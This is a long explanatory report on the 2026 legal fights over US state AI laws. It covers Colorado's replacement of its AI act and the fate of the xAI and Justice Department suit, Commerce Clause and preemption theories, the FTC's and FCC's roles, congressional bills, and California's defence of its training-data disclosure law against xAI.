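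The evidence for the claim is mostly timing. On 24 April there was still no bill. Sponsors introduced one on 1 May, the Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). But the session was due to end on 13 May and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June, so legislators had to act in those weeks with or without a lawsuit. They had also passed SB 24-205 late, on the last day of the 2024 session.

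The lawsuit may have reduced the pressure on legislators to replace the old law. Once Weiser had agreed not to enforce it, companies had less to fear if it remained in place.

Statements by legislators don't add much support. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said in March, before the lawsuit, that the working group was "attempting to keep the important parts of the policy", according to Cole. No sponsor is known to have named the federal intervention as the reason for the repeal. Cooper and colleagues suggested that Weiser might hold off on enforcement partly to "mollify the federal government", but Weiser has no vote in the legislature.

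Federal pressure before the lawsuit is harder to rule out. Trump had singled out Colorado's law in December 2025, and the working group began meeting more often a few weeks later, when the 2026 session started. PYMNTS's *Colorado Eying Possible Do-Over of Landmark AI Law* (2026) described the draft as closer to the Trump administration's priorities. But the start of a session is an ordinary reason to meet more often, and technology companies had been asking Colorado to loosen the law since 2024.

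Colorado would probably have replaced the law without the lawsuit. The suit may have persuaded a few hesitant legislators that another failure would be damaging, but there is no direct evidence of this. No judge ruled on the law, so its opponents did not defeat it in court.

### When a repeal ends a case

The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only live disputes. A case becomes moot when the court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief, and the judge must then dismiss it even if neither side asks. Repealing a law often moots a lawsuit that seeks only to stop officials from enforcing it. A claim for damages for past harm can survive a repeal, but xAI and the department did not ask for damages.

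In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), gun owners challenged a city rule that barred them from taking handguns to second homes or shooting ranges outside the city. The city changed the rule after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The Court held that the request for an injunction was moot because the owners had received what they asked for.

A government cannot always end a lawsuit by replacing the challenged law. In *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), a contractors' association challenged an ordinance that reserved 10% of the city's contract spending for businesses owned by women and minorities. After the Supreme Court took the case, Jacksonville repealed the ordinance and replaced it. The new one covered fewer groups and gave the city several ways to meet participation goals, but one of those ways was still to reserve contracts.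 The Court let the case continue because the new ordinance disadvantaged the contractors "in the same fundamental way", even if to a lesser degree.

The Court also worried that a city could repeal a law to avoid a ruling and then reenact it. That concern is weaker in Colorado, where the governor and attorney general had wanted to change the law long before anyone sued. A future legislature could revive the old duties, but courts usually require more than a bare possibility to let a case continue.

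The department's equal protection claims look much more like the New York case. Colorado has removed the duties that allegedly pushed companies to discriminate and the exception that allegedly permitted discrimination. SB 26-189 does not require companies to compare their results by race or sex.

The old law technically remains law until the end of 2026, which could complicate this. Colorado generally preserves penalties for violations that occurred before a repeal, so xAI could argue that it still needs protection for conduct between 30 June and 31 December. Weiser or his successor could probably answer that argument with a binding promise never to enforce the old law against conduct in those months.

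As of mid-November, nobody had asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, according to the docket at Clearinghouse. The parties had little reason to ask, because the agreed stay had suspended their deadlines and given xAI time to rewrite its complaint.

### What an amended complaint could attack

xAI's claim about compelled disclosures has the best chance of surviving among its free-speech claims. Developers still have to describe their systems' risks and harmful uses, and xAI could argue that this burdens its speech in the same fundamental way. But the argument is weaker than before, because developers now send this information to their business customers and do not have to explain publicly how they prevent "algorithmic discrimination". A court is more likely to see a list of a product's known limitations as ordinary factual information.

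xAI's other free-speech claim, that Colorado would force it to change Grok's answers, has little left to attack because the duty of care is gone. Its vagueness claim would need new targets, such as "materially influence" or "commercially reasonable", and the attorney general's rules may make those terms clearer. xAI could also rewrite its interstate commerce claims, since Colorado still regulates companies based in other states.

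xAI would first have to show that the new law applies to Grok, which may be difficult. In its original complaint it relied on customers in law, health care and finance. SB 26-189 does not cover legal services, and it exempts most health care providers and the vendors that serve them. xAI's example from finance was firms that use Grok to decide whether customers get refunds, and it is not clear that a refund counts as a consequential decision. xAI might also qualify for the chatbot exemption if it stopped offering Grok for consequential decisions and prohibited that use in its business terms, though a judge might not expect it to give up customers to avoid the law.

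xAI has a more obvious stake in the Chatbot Safety Act. Companies that operate chatbots will have to estimate users' ages, tell users that they are talking to an AI and send the state annual reports. xAI could ask to add a challenge to that law, but this would be a new dispute, not a surviving part of the old one.

The department has fewer options because it raised only equal protection claims. It could challenge section 6-1-1707 on the theory that the threat of discrimination lawsuits pushes developers to adjust their models by race. If existing law did not already make developers liable for their customers' decisions, the department could argue that Colorado had added to that pressure. But it would mostly be challenging the state's general civil rights laws, which apply to employers and lenders whether or not they use AI. It would also have to explain how the section injures the United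 States, especially if xAI dropped its own equal protection claim, which allowed the department to join the case.

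## The Commerce Clause and preemption arguments

The first two grounds Trump's December 2025 order lists for challenging state AI laws are that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that federal law preempts them. The Justice Department used neither in its Colorado complaint, and both would be hard to win on now. In 2023 the Supreme Court made it difficult to challenge a state law under the Dormant Commerce Clause unless the law favors local businesses, and most state AI laws do not. Preemption requires a federal law that displaces the state one, and Congress has not passed a general law on AI.

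The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried to get around the second problem in July 2026 by proposing a policy statement on AI and "accuracy". Courts would probably give the statement little weight. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would preempt state AI laws, but none had passed by early December.

### What states may not do to interstate commerce

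Courts developed the Dormant Commerce Clause as a limit on states partly because state legislators have an incentive to help local businesses in ways that harm people who cannot vote for them. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls this the risk of "state self-aggrandizement". Challengers have relied on three versions of the limit.

The clearest Commerce Clause rule bars states from discriminating, which means treating in-state businesses better than their out-of-state competitors. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let local wineries ship wine directly to customers but barred out-of-state wineries from doing so or made it harder for them. A state can defend such a law only by showing that it has no other reasonable way to achieve a legitimate purpose, and states rarely manage this. Jed Stiglitz, who directs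 Cornell University's Center for Law and AI, said that discrimination is the core of the argument the administration seems to have in mind, according to Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025).

The Pike balancing test covers laws that treat local and outside businesses alike. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although it already had a packing shed 31 miles away in California. Complying would have required a new plant costing about $200,000, and Arizona's only benefit would have been the prestige of having its name on the boxes. The Court ruled for the company and wrote that judges should uphold an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

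The last limit concerns conduct in other states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law that made brewers promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states, which restricted what they could charge in those states too. Lawyers read *Healy* and similar cases as broadly barring any state law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. AI companies would benefit greatly from such a rule, because a developer usually trains one model and offers it nationwide.

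### What the pork case left

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened two of these arguments. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Two farm groups sued, alleging that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2%. They did not claim that the law discriminated against out-of-state producers, and they lost 5–4.

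No justice accepted the broad rule against regulating conduct in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read *Healy* and the related cases as discrimination cases, because the states in those cases had tried to take away their neighbors' price advantages. He reasoned that in a national economy, many state laws influence what people do in other states. He left room for a much narrower rule against laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state.

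The justices split over Pike. *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls the decision "very splintered".

| Justices | Could judges weigh this law's burdens against its benefits? | Did the farm groups allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | For California |
| Barrett | No | Yes | For California |
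| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | For California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | To let the farm groups' Pike claim continue |

Six justices therefore preserved the Pike test, and five thought the farm groups had alleged a serious burden, but only four held both views. If the justices hold to these views, a company challenging a state AI law would need one more vote. It could persuade Sonia Sotomayor or Elena Kagan that its burden was heavier than the farmers', or persuade Amy Coney Barrett that the law's costs and benefits were easier to compare than money and the welfare of pigs.

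*Ross* left the ban on discrimination intact. Gorsuch also acknowledged a group of older cases in which the Court had struck down nondiscriminatory laws that impeded trucks and trains. One, *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), concerned an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks. Nearly every other state allowed straight ones, and Arkansas required them.

### Testing the argument on Illinois's safety framework law

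A new Illinois law, SB 315, is a good test of these arguments. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose similar duties. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, because Illinois requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge the models.

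A claim that the Illinois law discriminates against out-of-state companies would be weak. The costs fall on outsiders because none of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations, and since the state had no oil producers, only out-of-state companies lost their stations. The Court upheld the law because other out-of-state companies could still compete with local dealers on equal terms.

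The Justice Department would have a stronger argument if it combined Pike with the transport cases. Its lawyers could argue that a model is a single national product, like a freight train that cannot be a different length in each state. Developers test and secure a model mostly outside Illinois, long before anyone there uses it. Each state could define catastrophic risk differently and set its own timetable for reporting it. Illinois would gain little from its own law, because the biggest developers already publish frameworks for California, and a catastrophe would be a national problem that Congress is better placed to handle.

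Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made the general version of this case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the outcome. They argued that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, and that Congress's inaction does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. The R Street Institute, a think tank, tried to distinguish *Ross* in *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* by arguing that AI is much more closely tied to interstate commerce and speech than older products were.

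Illinois has good replies. Writing a document costs far less than rebuilding barns. If a developer with annual costs of $1 billion spent $2 million on its framework (both figures are invented), its costs would rise by about 0.2%. Sotomayor and Kagan found an alleged rise of 9.2% insufficient. The point about California helps both sides. A developer that has already written a framework for one state gives Illinois residents less new information by publishing it again, but it also has less new work to do.

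The danger of fifty conflicting state frameworks is still hypothetical. A developer can usually satisfy several disclosure laws with one long document, unlike the truckers who could not use the same mudguards in Illinois and Arkansas. The federal argument would be much stronger if two states imposed duties that no single way of testing a model could meet.

An older Illinois case, *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), suggests another place the limit might lie. The Supreme Court struck down a state law that let an Illinois official block a takeover offer to a company's stockholders nationwide. SB 315 would have a similar problem if it let Illinois stop a developer from releasing a model nationwide until the state approved its framework, but a duty to publish does not give the state that power. The Court has also allowed states to regulate securities sales within their borders since 1917, which supports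 Akerman's comparison.

*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably determine which state its users are in. If a state restricted what chatbots may tell people, a developer that can locate its users could apply the restriction only in that state. If the developer could comply only by retraining the model for everyone, it would have a better Commerce Clause claim than it has against SB 315.

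Illinois would probably win. The Institute for Law & AI called the Commerce Clause argument "legally meritless" against the state laws named in a draft of Trump's order, including California's SB 53. "Meritless" goes a little far, since four justices would have let the pork producers' Pike claim continue, but the institute seems right that the argument would fail.

Even some people who want courts to restrain the states accept that *Ross* was a setback. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) complained of the Court's "significant retreat" from policing state laws that reach beyond state borders. Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a new test, in which a judge would first ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. The test builds on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let a man run a bus line to Oregon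 because it thought the route already had enough service. SB 315 does not keep anyone out of the market, so it would probably pass that test too.

### Three kinds of preemption

Under Article VI of the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. This can happen in three ways:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. For example, it barred states from imposing their own health-based requirements on advertisements for properly labeled cigarettes.
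- **Field preemption:** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry immigration papers because Congress had taken over the whole subject of registering foreigners.
- **Conflict preemption:** a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers phase in a mix of airbags and other restraints, so an injured driver could not sue Honda under local law for leaving out an airbag.

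Express and field preemption are of little use against state AI laws for now, because Congress has not expressly overridden those laws or regulated AI thoroughly. To argue preemption, the Justice Department would have to find a conflict between a state AI law and a federal statute on some other subject.

A state law that conflicts only with an executive order remains valid. Under Article VI, the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes override state law, and courts give the same force to binding rules that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them, as Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* explains. A president's instructions to his own officials do not have that force.

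The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to reconsider the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners, as an international court had ordered. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that it could because Congress had not authorized the directive. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not preempt state law. Trump can make light regulation of AI a federal priority, but that priority alone does not preempt state AI laws.

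Agencies can do more than the President can alone, but only within limits that Congress sets. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power. Trump's order assigned tasks to the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the dispute is whether Congress gave either agency enough power to carry out its tasks.

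### The FTC's proposed statement

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Trump gave the FTC until mid-March to explain when this ban would preempt state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". The commission voted 2–0 on 1 July to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it published on 7 July. It took comments until 31 July and is not known to have adopted a final version by early December.

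Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives a detailed account of the commission's reasoning, which has four steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best and most accurate output they can produce.
2. Customers reasonably believe this.
3. A company that steers its system toward a goal that users did not request and would not expect is deceiving them, unless it makes the goal clear.
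4. A state law that requires such steering without disclosure conflicts with Section 5, and Section 5 preempts it.

Under this theory, if a chatbot invents a court case because of the limits of the technology, the FTC would not treat the error itself as deception, though it might object if the company had exaggerated the chatbot's reliability. The commission's example of deception is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices".

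Colorado is the main example of a state that might force companies to do this. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models. Colorado had already repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the commission argued that the replacement law raises similar concerns because a developer may still be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate.

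The fourth step is true but limited. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the commission as writing that a state law requiring a company to deceive customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, but such a law is hard to find. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks loan applicants, and it adjusts the tool to narrow a racial gap because it fears a discrimination suit in Colorado. If it advertises the rankings as pure predictions of who will repay, the FTC might call that deceptive. But SB 26-189 does not forbid the company from telling its customers about the adjustment, so it could comply with both laws by disclosing it.

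The FTC could fall back on arguing that state laws are an obstacle to federal law, as in the Honda case. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency might argue that these laws make hidden distortion more likely by pressing developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to explain fully. Under the proposal, a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the commission gave little guidance on what would be. If an adjustment is nearly impossible to explain to users, a state that pushes companies to make it is at least hindering honest marketing. This is the best argument for preemption under Section 5, but in the Honda case regulators had adopted a detailed, binding rule about restraints, while Section 5 is a general ban on deception that does not mention AI accuracy.

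The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), Andrea Joy Campbell, filed comments for twenty states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia. They objected to the idea that a model has a neutral, truthful output that a state could tamper with. Developers shape outputs by choosing the training data and how to fine-tune the model, and correcting a bias in the data can make the model more accurate. Developers also block some outputs for good reasons, such as instructions for making weapons. The attorneys general argued that customers expect products to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination.

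On preemption, they cited the commission's concession that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. Congress wrote a preemption clause for cigarettes but did not put one in Section 5. They argued that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. EPIC (2026) likewise rejected the suggestion that a company might violate Section 5 by obeying a state AI law.

Some critics of heavy regulation have doubts too. Before the proposal came out, Andy Jung argued in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the commission has limited power to displace state law. His organization, TechFreedom (2026), told the FTC that none of its consumer protection cases on AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. The commission's earlier statements on unfairness and deception summarized principles that judges and commissioners had already worked out, but it has no such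 body of decisions on AI.

Courts have given little weight to similar declarations by other agencies. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company relied on a preamble in which the Food and Drug Administration had announced that its approval of a label preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the preamble, partly because the agency had not first let states comment. The FTC did let states comment first, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges have had to decide for themselves what a federal statute means.

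A binding FTC rule would be a stronger basis for preemption, but it could also fail. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), a federal appeals court threw out a rule against state restrictions on optometrists' businesses, holding that Congress had not given the commission authority over states acting as sovereigns.

There is also a free-speech problem. Arnold & Porter expects AI companies to argue that deciding how a model responds is an editorial judgment, and that a policy against "ideological" steering punishes certain views. xAI made the same kind of argument against Colorado. If a court agreed with xAI that designing a chatbot is protected speech, the FTC would find it harder to regulate the design and would have to show that it objected only to misleading marketing.

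The proposal would have little effect on a law like SB 315 in any case, because a developer can publish a safety framework without changing its model's outputs.

### The FCC and a disclosure standard

The FCC regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications services. Its assignment would affect SB 315 more directly, because Trump told it to consider setting nationwide rules on what AI developers must report and disclose. Those rules would override any conflicting state laws. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the assignment, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards*.

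The FCC is not known to have opened a proceeding on such rules. Its 90-day deadline runs from the date the Commerce Department publishes its list of state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). That list was late, so the 90 days may never have started.

Before Trump signed his order, the FCC had already asked about preempting state AI rules in two 2025 proceedings on obstacles to building communications networks. In the one on wireless networks, it asked for "legal theories" for preemption under two sections of the Communications Act, according to the law firm HWG LLP (2025). Section 332(c)(7) mainly concerns local decisions about where to put cell towers. Section 253 is broader. It forbids states to prohibit telecommunications services and lets the FCC preempt laws that do, as Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation* explains. Industry groups supported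 the inquiry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

Phone companies use AI to run their networks, so a state law that stopped them might fall under section 253. But a duty to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to prohibit anyone from offering phone service. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah, told the commission that its question about AI went far beyond its authority (State attorneys general, 2025). EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups made the same objection.

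The FCC also lost a similar preemption dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. After repealing its own net neutrality rules, it tried to bar states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down that blanket ban because the commission could not preempt state rules in an area where it had no power to regulate. To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would first have to show that Congress gave it some power over AI developers.

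### The bills in Congress

Congress could avoid all these problems by passing a statute with an express preemption clause. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for such a statute, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

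The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws to AI and regulate the businesses and people who use it. They could also protect minors and set conditions for the AI that state agencies buy.

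The FRONTIER Act is narrower than Trump's order, but it targets laws like SB 315, whose main purpose is risk transparency. It would affect Colorado's notice requirements for employers and banks much less, because those requirements apply to deployers.

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary that calls for "floor preemption". Under this approach, Congress would set a minimum, and states could keep any law that protects people more. Deciding which laws qualify could be difficult. For example, if the federal standard required a short report every three months and a state required a long one every year, it would not be obvious which protects people more.

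*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a separate Senate draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. States that want stricter rules might prefer this bill to the White House's framework, since Congress would be replacing their laws with substantial duties.

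None of these proposals had become law by early December. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not move quickly. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could veto a bill that leaves the strictest state laws in place, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

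### What would settle the arguments

The most useful ruling on the Commerce Clause would be an appeals court decision applying *Pike* to a law like SB 315 or SB 53. A developer could bring that case now, and the Justice Department might try to join or support it. xAI's Colorado suit includes interstate commerce claims, but xAI would have to rewrite them for the new law. Even then, a ruling on a notice requirement for employers might offer little guidance on safety frameworks. Only the Supreme Court could resolve the split it left in *Ross*.

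A ruling on the FTC's theory could come from an ordinary enforcement case. The commission could accuse a company of secretly adjusting its model, and the company could reply that a state law required the change. Or a state could sue a company under such a law, and the company could argue that Section 5 preempts it. In either case, the judge would probably ask whether the company could have both obeyed the state law and told its customers the truth about its model, and if so, most of the theory would fail.

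A statute would be more decisive, and it could help either side. An express preemption clause would end the dispute over every state law it clearly covered. But Congress can also let states burden interstate commerce in ways the courts would otherwise forbid, as it did for insurance in 1945. If Congress adopted Trahan's floor, states might argue that it had authorized their stricter laws, which would protect them from Commerce Clause suits as well. The Supreme Court has required Congress to make that intention unmistakably clear, though, and a clause that only saves stricter state laws from preemption might not be enough.

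## How other states responded

States kept passing AI laws in 2026, including one on the most capable models, a type of law the White House wants Congress to override. California, Illinois and New Jersey kept hiring rules that are open to the same equal protection argument as Colorado's repealed law. California also defended a disclosure law against xAI, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws. The threat of a federal lawsuit may have discouraged some legislators, but most of the evidence for that would not be in public records.

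### New laws after the task force began

Illinois's SB 315 is the best evidence that a state was willing to risk a federal suit. Illinois enacted it in July 2026, when the task force was six months old and the Justice Department had already joined the Colorado case. The law requires safety frameworks and, from 2028, annual independent audits of the largest developers. No state had required such audits before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Legislators went further than California had with SB 53, on a subject where the White House had asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

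New York's RAISE Act is weaker evidence of how states responded to the task force, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after Trump's order but before Bondi created the task force. Legislators had agreed to amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. Hochul presented the changes as a shared standard for the two states, not as a concession to the federal government.

Several states also passed laws to protect children. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety. Among other things, they require AI companies to adopt guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. These laws are weaker evidence of states' willingness to defy the White House, because Trump's order would leave child safety out of the national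 framework it proposes.

Broad laws like Colorado's had already lost favor. A March survey by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, counted 44 states with at least one AI law but reported that the momentum for comprehensive ones had "fizzled". That change began before the order. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in March 2025.

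Federal pressure seems to have mattered in Utah. HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill, would have required developers of the most capable models to publish safety and child protection plans. Axios reported that in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leaders it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The session ended in March without the bill passing. Because the White House was pressing members of the President's own party, this is better evidence of political influence than of fear of a lawsuit.

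### Hiring rules open to the same attack

Other states besides Colorado have made companies responsible for unintended disparities in the results of their AI systems. The table compares three states that still do with Texas, which requires proof of intent. Most of the details come from National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026).

| State | In force since | Can an unintended disparity violate the rule? | Other features |
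|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 | Yes | Software vendors can be liable as the employer's agents; employers must keep records for four years |
| New Jersey | December 2025 | Yes | General rules on disparate impact, which also cover automated hiring tools |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Employers must tell applicants about the AI; repeat offenders face up to $70,000 per violation |
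| Texas | 1 January 2026 | No, not by itself | Covers AI in general, not just hiring |

In the earlier example, a hiring tool picks Black applicants at 70% of the rate for white applicants. A rejected applicant in Illinois could file a complaint without claiming the employer intended the gap, while in Texas the gap alone would not be enough to prove a violation.

The Justice Department could argue that California, Illinois and New Jersey are pressuring employers to adjust their tools by race, as it argued about Colorado. California's rules might be the easiest target, because they make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to count their results by race and act on what they find. The department's other claim, about Colorado's diversity exception, would apply only to states with a similar exception.

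But these rules are closer to Title VII than SB 24-205 was. They mostly apply ordinary employment discrimination law to software, so a judge would find it harder to strike them down without casting doubt on Title VII itself. The department would also have trouble bringing a challenge, because it joined the Colorado case under a law that requires an existing equal protection suit, and nobody is known to have filed one against these three states' rules.

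Even if the task force won such a case, employers would still face pressure from lawsuits under federal law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing Workday under federal law, alleging that its screening software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. According to the National Law Review, Workday disclosed that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications.

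The three states did not necessarily keep these rules out of defiance. All three had adopted them before the task force existed, and a legislature can keep a law without voting on it. A vote to reject a repeal bill would be better evidence of defiance.

### California's defense of its training-data law

In *xAI v. Bonta*, California has defended a law that requires AI companies to describe their training data. The law, AB 2013, covers developers that offer generative AI to Californians. They must post a "high-level summary" of the data on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them.

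Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers free products as well as paid ones, and releases as far back as 2022. It has no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, it said, gave away no secrets. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which Judge Jesus Bernal denied on 4 March.

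xAI did win one point. California argued that the company had no standing, meaning no concrete injury that would let it sue. Bernal disagreed because xAI did not want to disclose more and the state would not promise to leave it alone, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

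The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a trade secret can count as property. Bernal accepted that a dataset might be a trade secret, but xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general and did not allege that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI could try to fix this by giving the judge specifics under seal. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that xAI could also benefit from the law's coverage of older models. Such claims depend partly on whether a company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information, and a developer that assembled a dataset in 2022 could not have known about a law from 2024.

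**Free speech.** xAI argued that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok. The result depends largely on which of three tests a court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

- **Strict scrutiny:** the test that xAI also wanted in Colorado, which few laws survive.
- **The *Central Hudson* test:** for commercial speech, the state needs a substantial goal, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
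- **The *Zauderer* test:** the state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial goal and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that qualify for this test survive.

Bernal started from strict scrutiny, the default under appeals court precedent when a state makes a company publish information. He then found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps customers compare AI models. That left two less demanding tests, *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*. He chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising. *Central Hudson* is the stricter of the two, although PPC Land says the reverse.

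xAI also argued that California was trying to influence Grok's answers by exposing "biases" in its data. Bernal replied that this language came from a labor group that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator. He thought consumers might have ordinary reasons to want the information, such as checking whether a developer had trained a model on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

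The judge still found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, according to the extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Evidence could show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California demands more than it needs, but that possibility was not enough for an injunction.

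xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI had used the word throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He also thought the law's list of twelve topics probably gave companies enough guidance, even though it is not exhaustive.

California's Department of Justice called the ruling a "key win", according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction but did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

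Minnesota also defeated xAI's request for a preliminary injunction against its ban on AI nudification apps in September, but xAI appealed. *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (gen-ai.news, October 2026) reported that the company had since blocked the law, but this is unconfirmed.

### The appeal, and whether the United States filed in it

xAI appealed the California ruling on 17 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief in May, it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta replied in July that the required disclosures are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

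Three judges heard the case on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is a weak point in California's argument, because the twelve topics the summaries must cover are only a minimum. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Meanwhile, Bernal has paused his part of the case, and developers still have to post their summaries.

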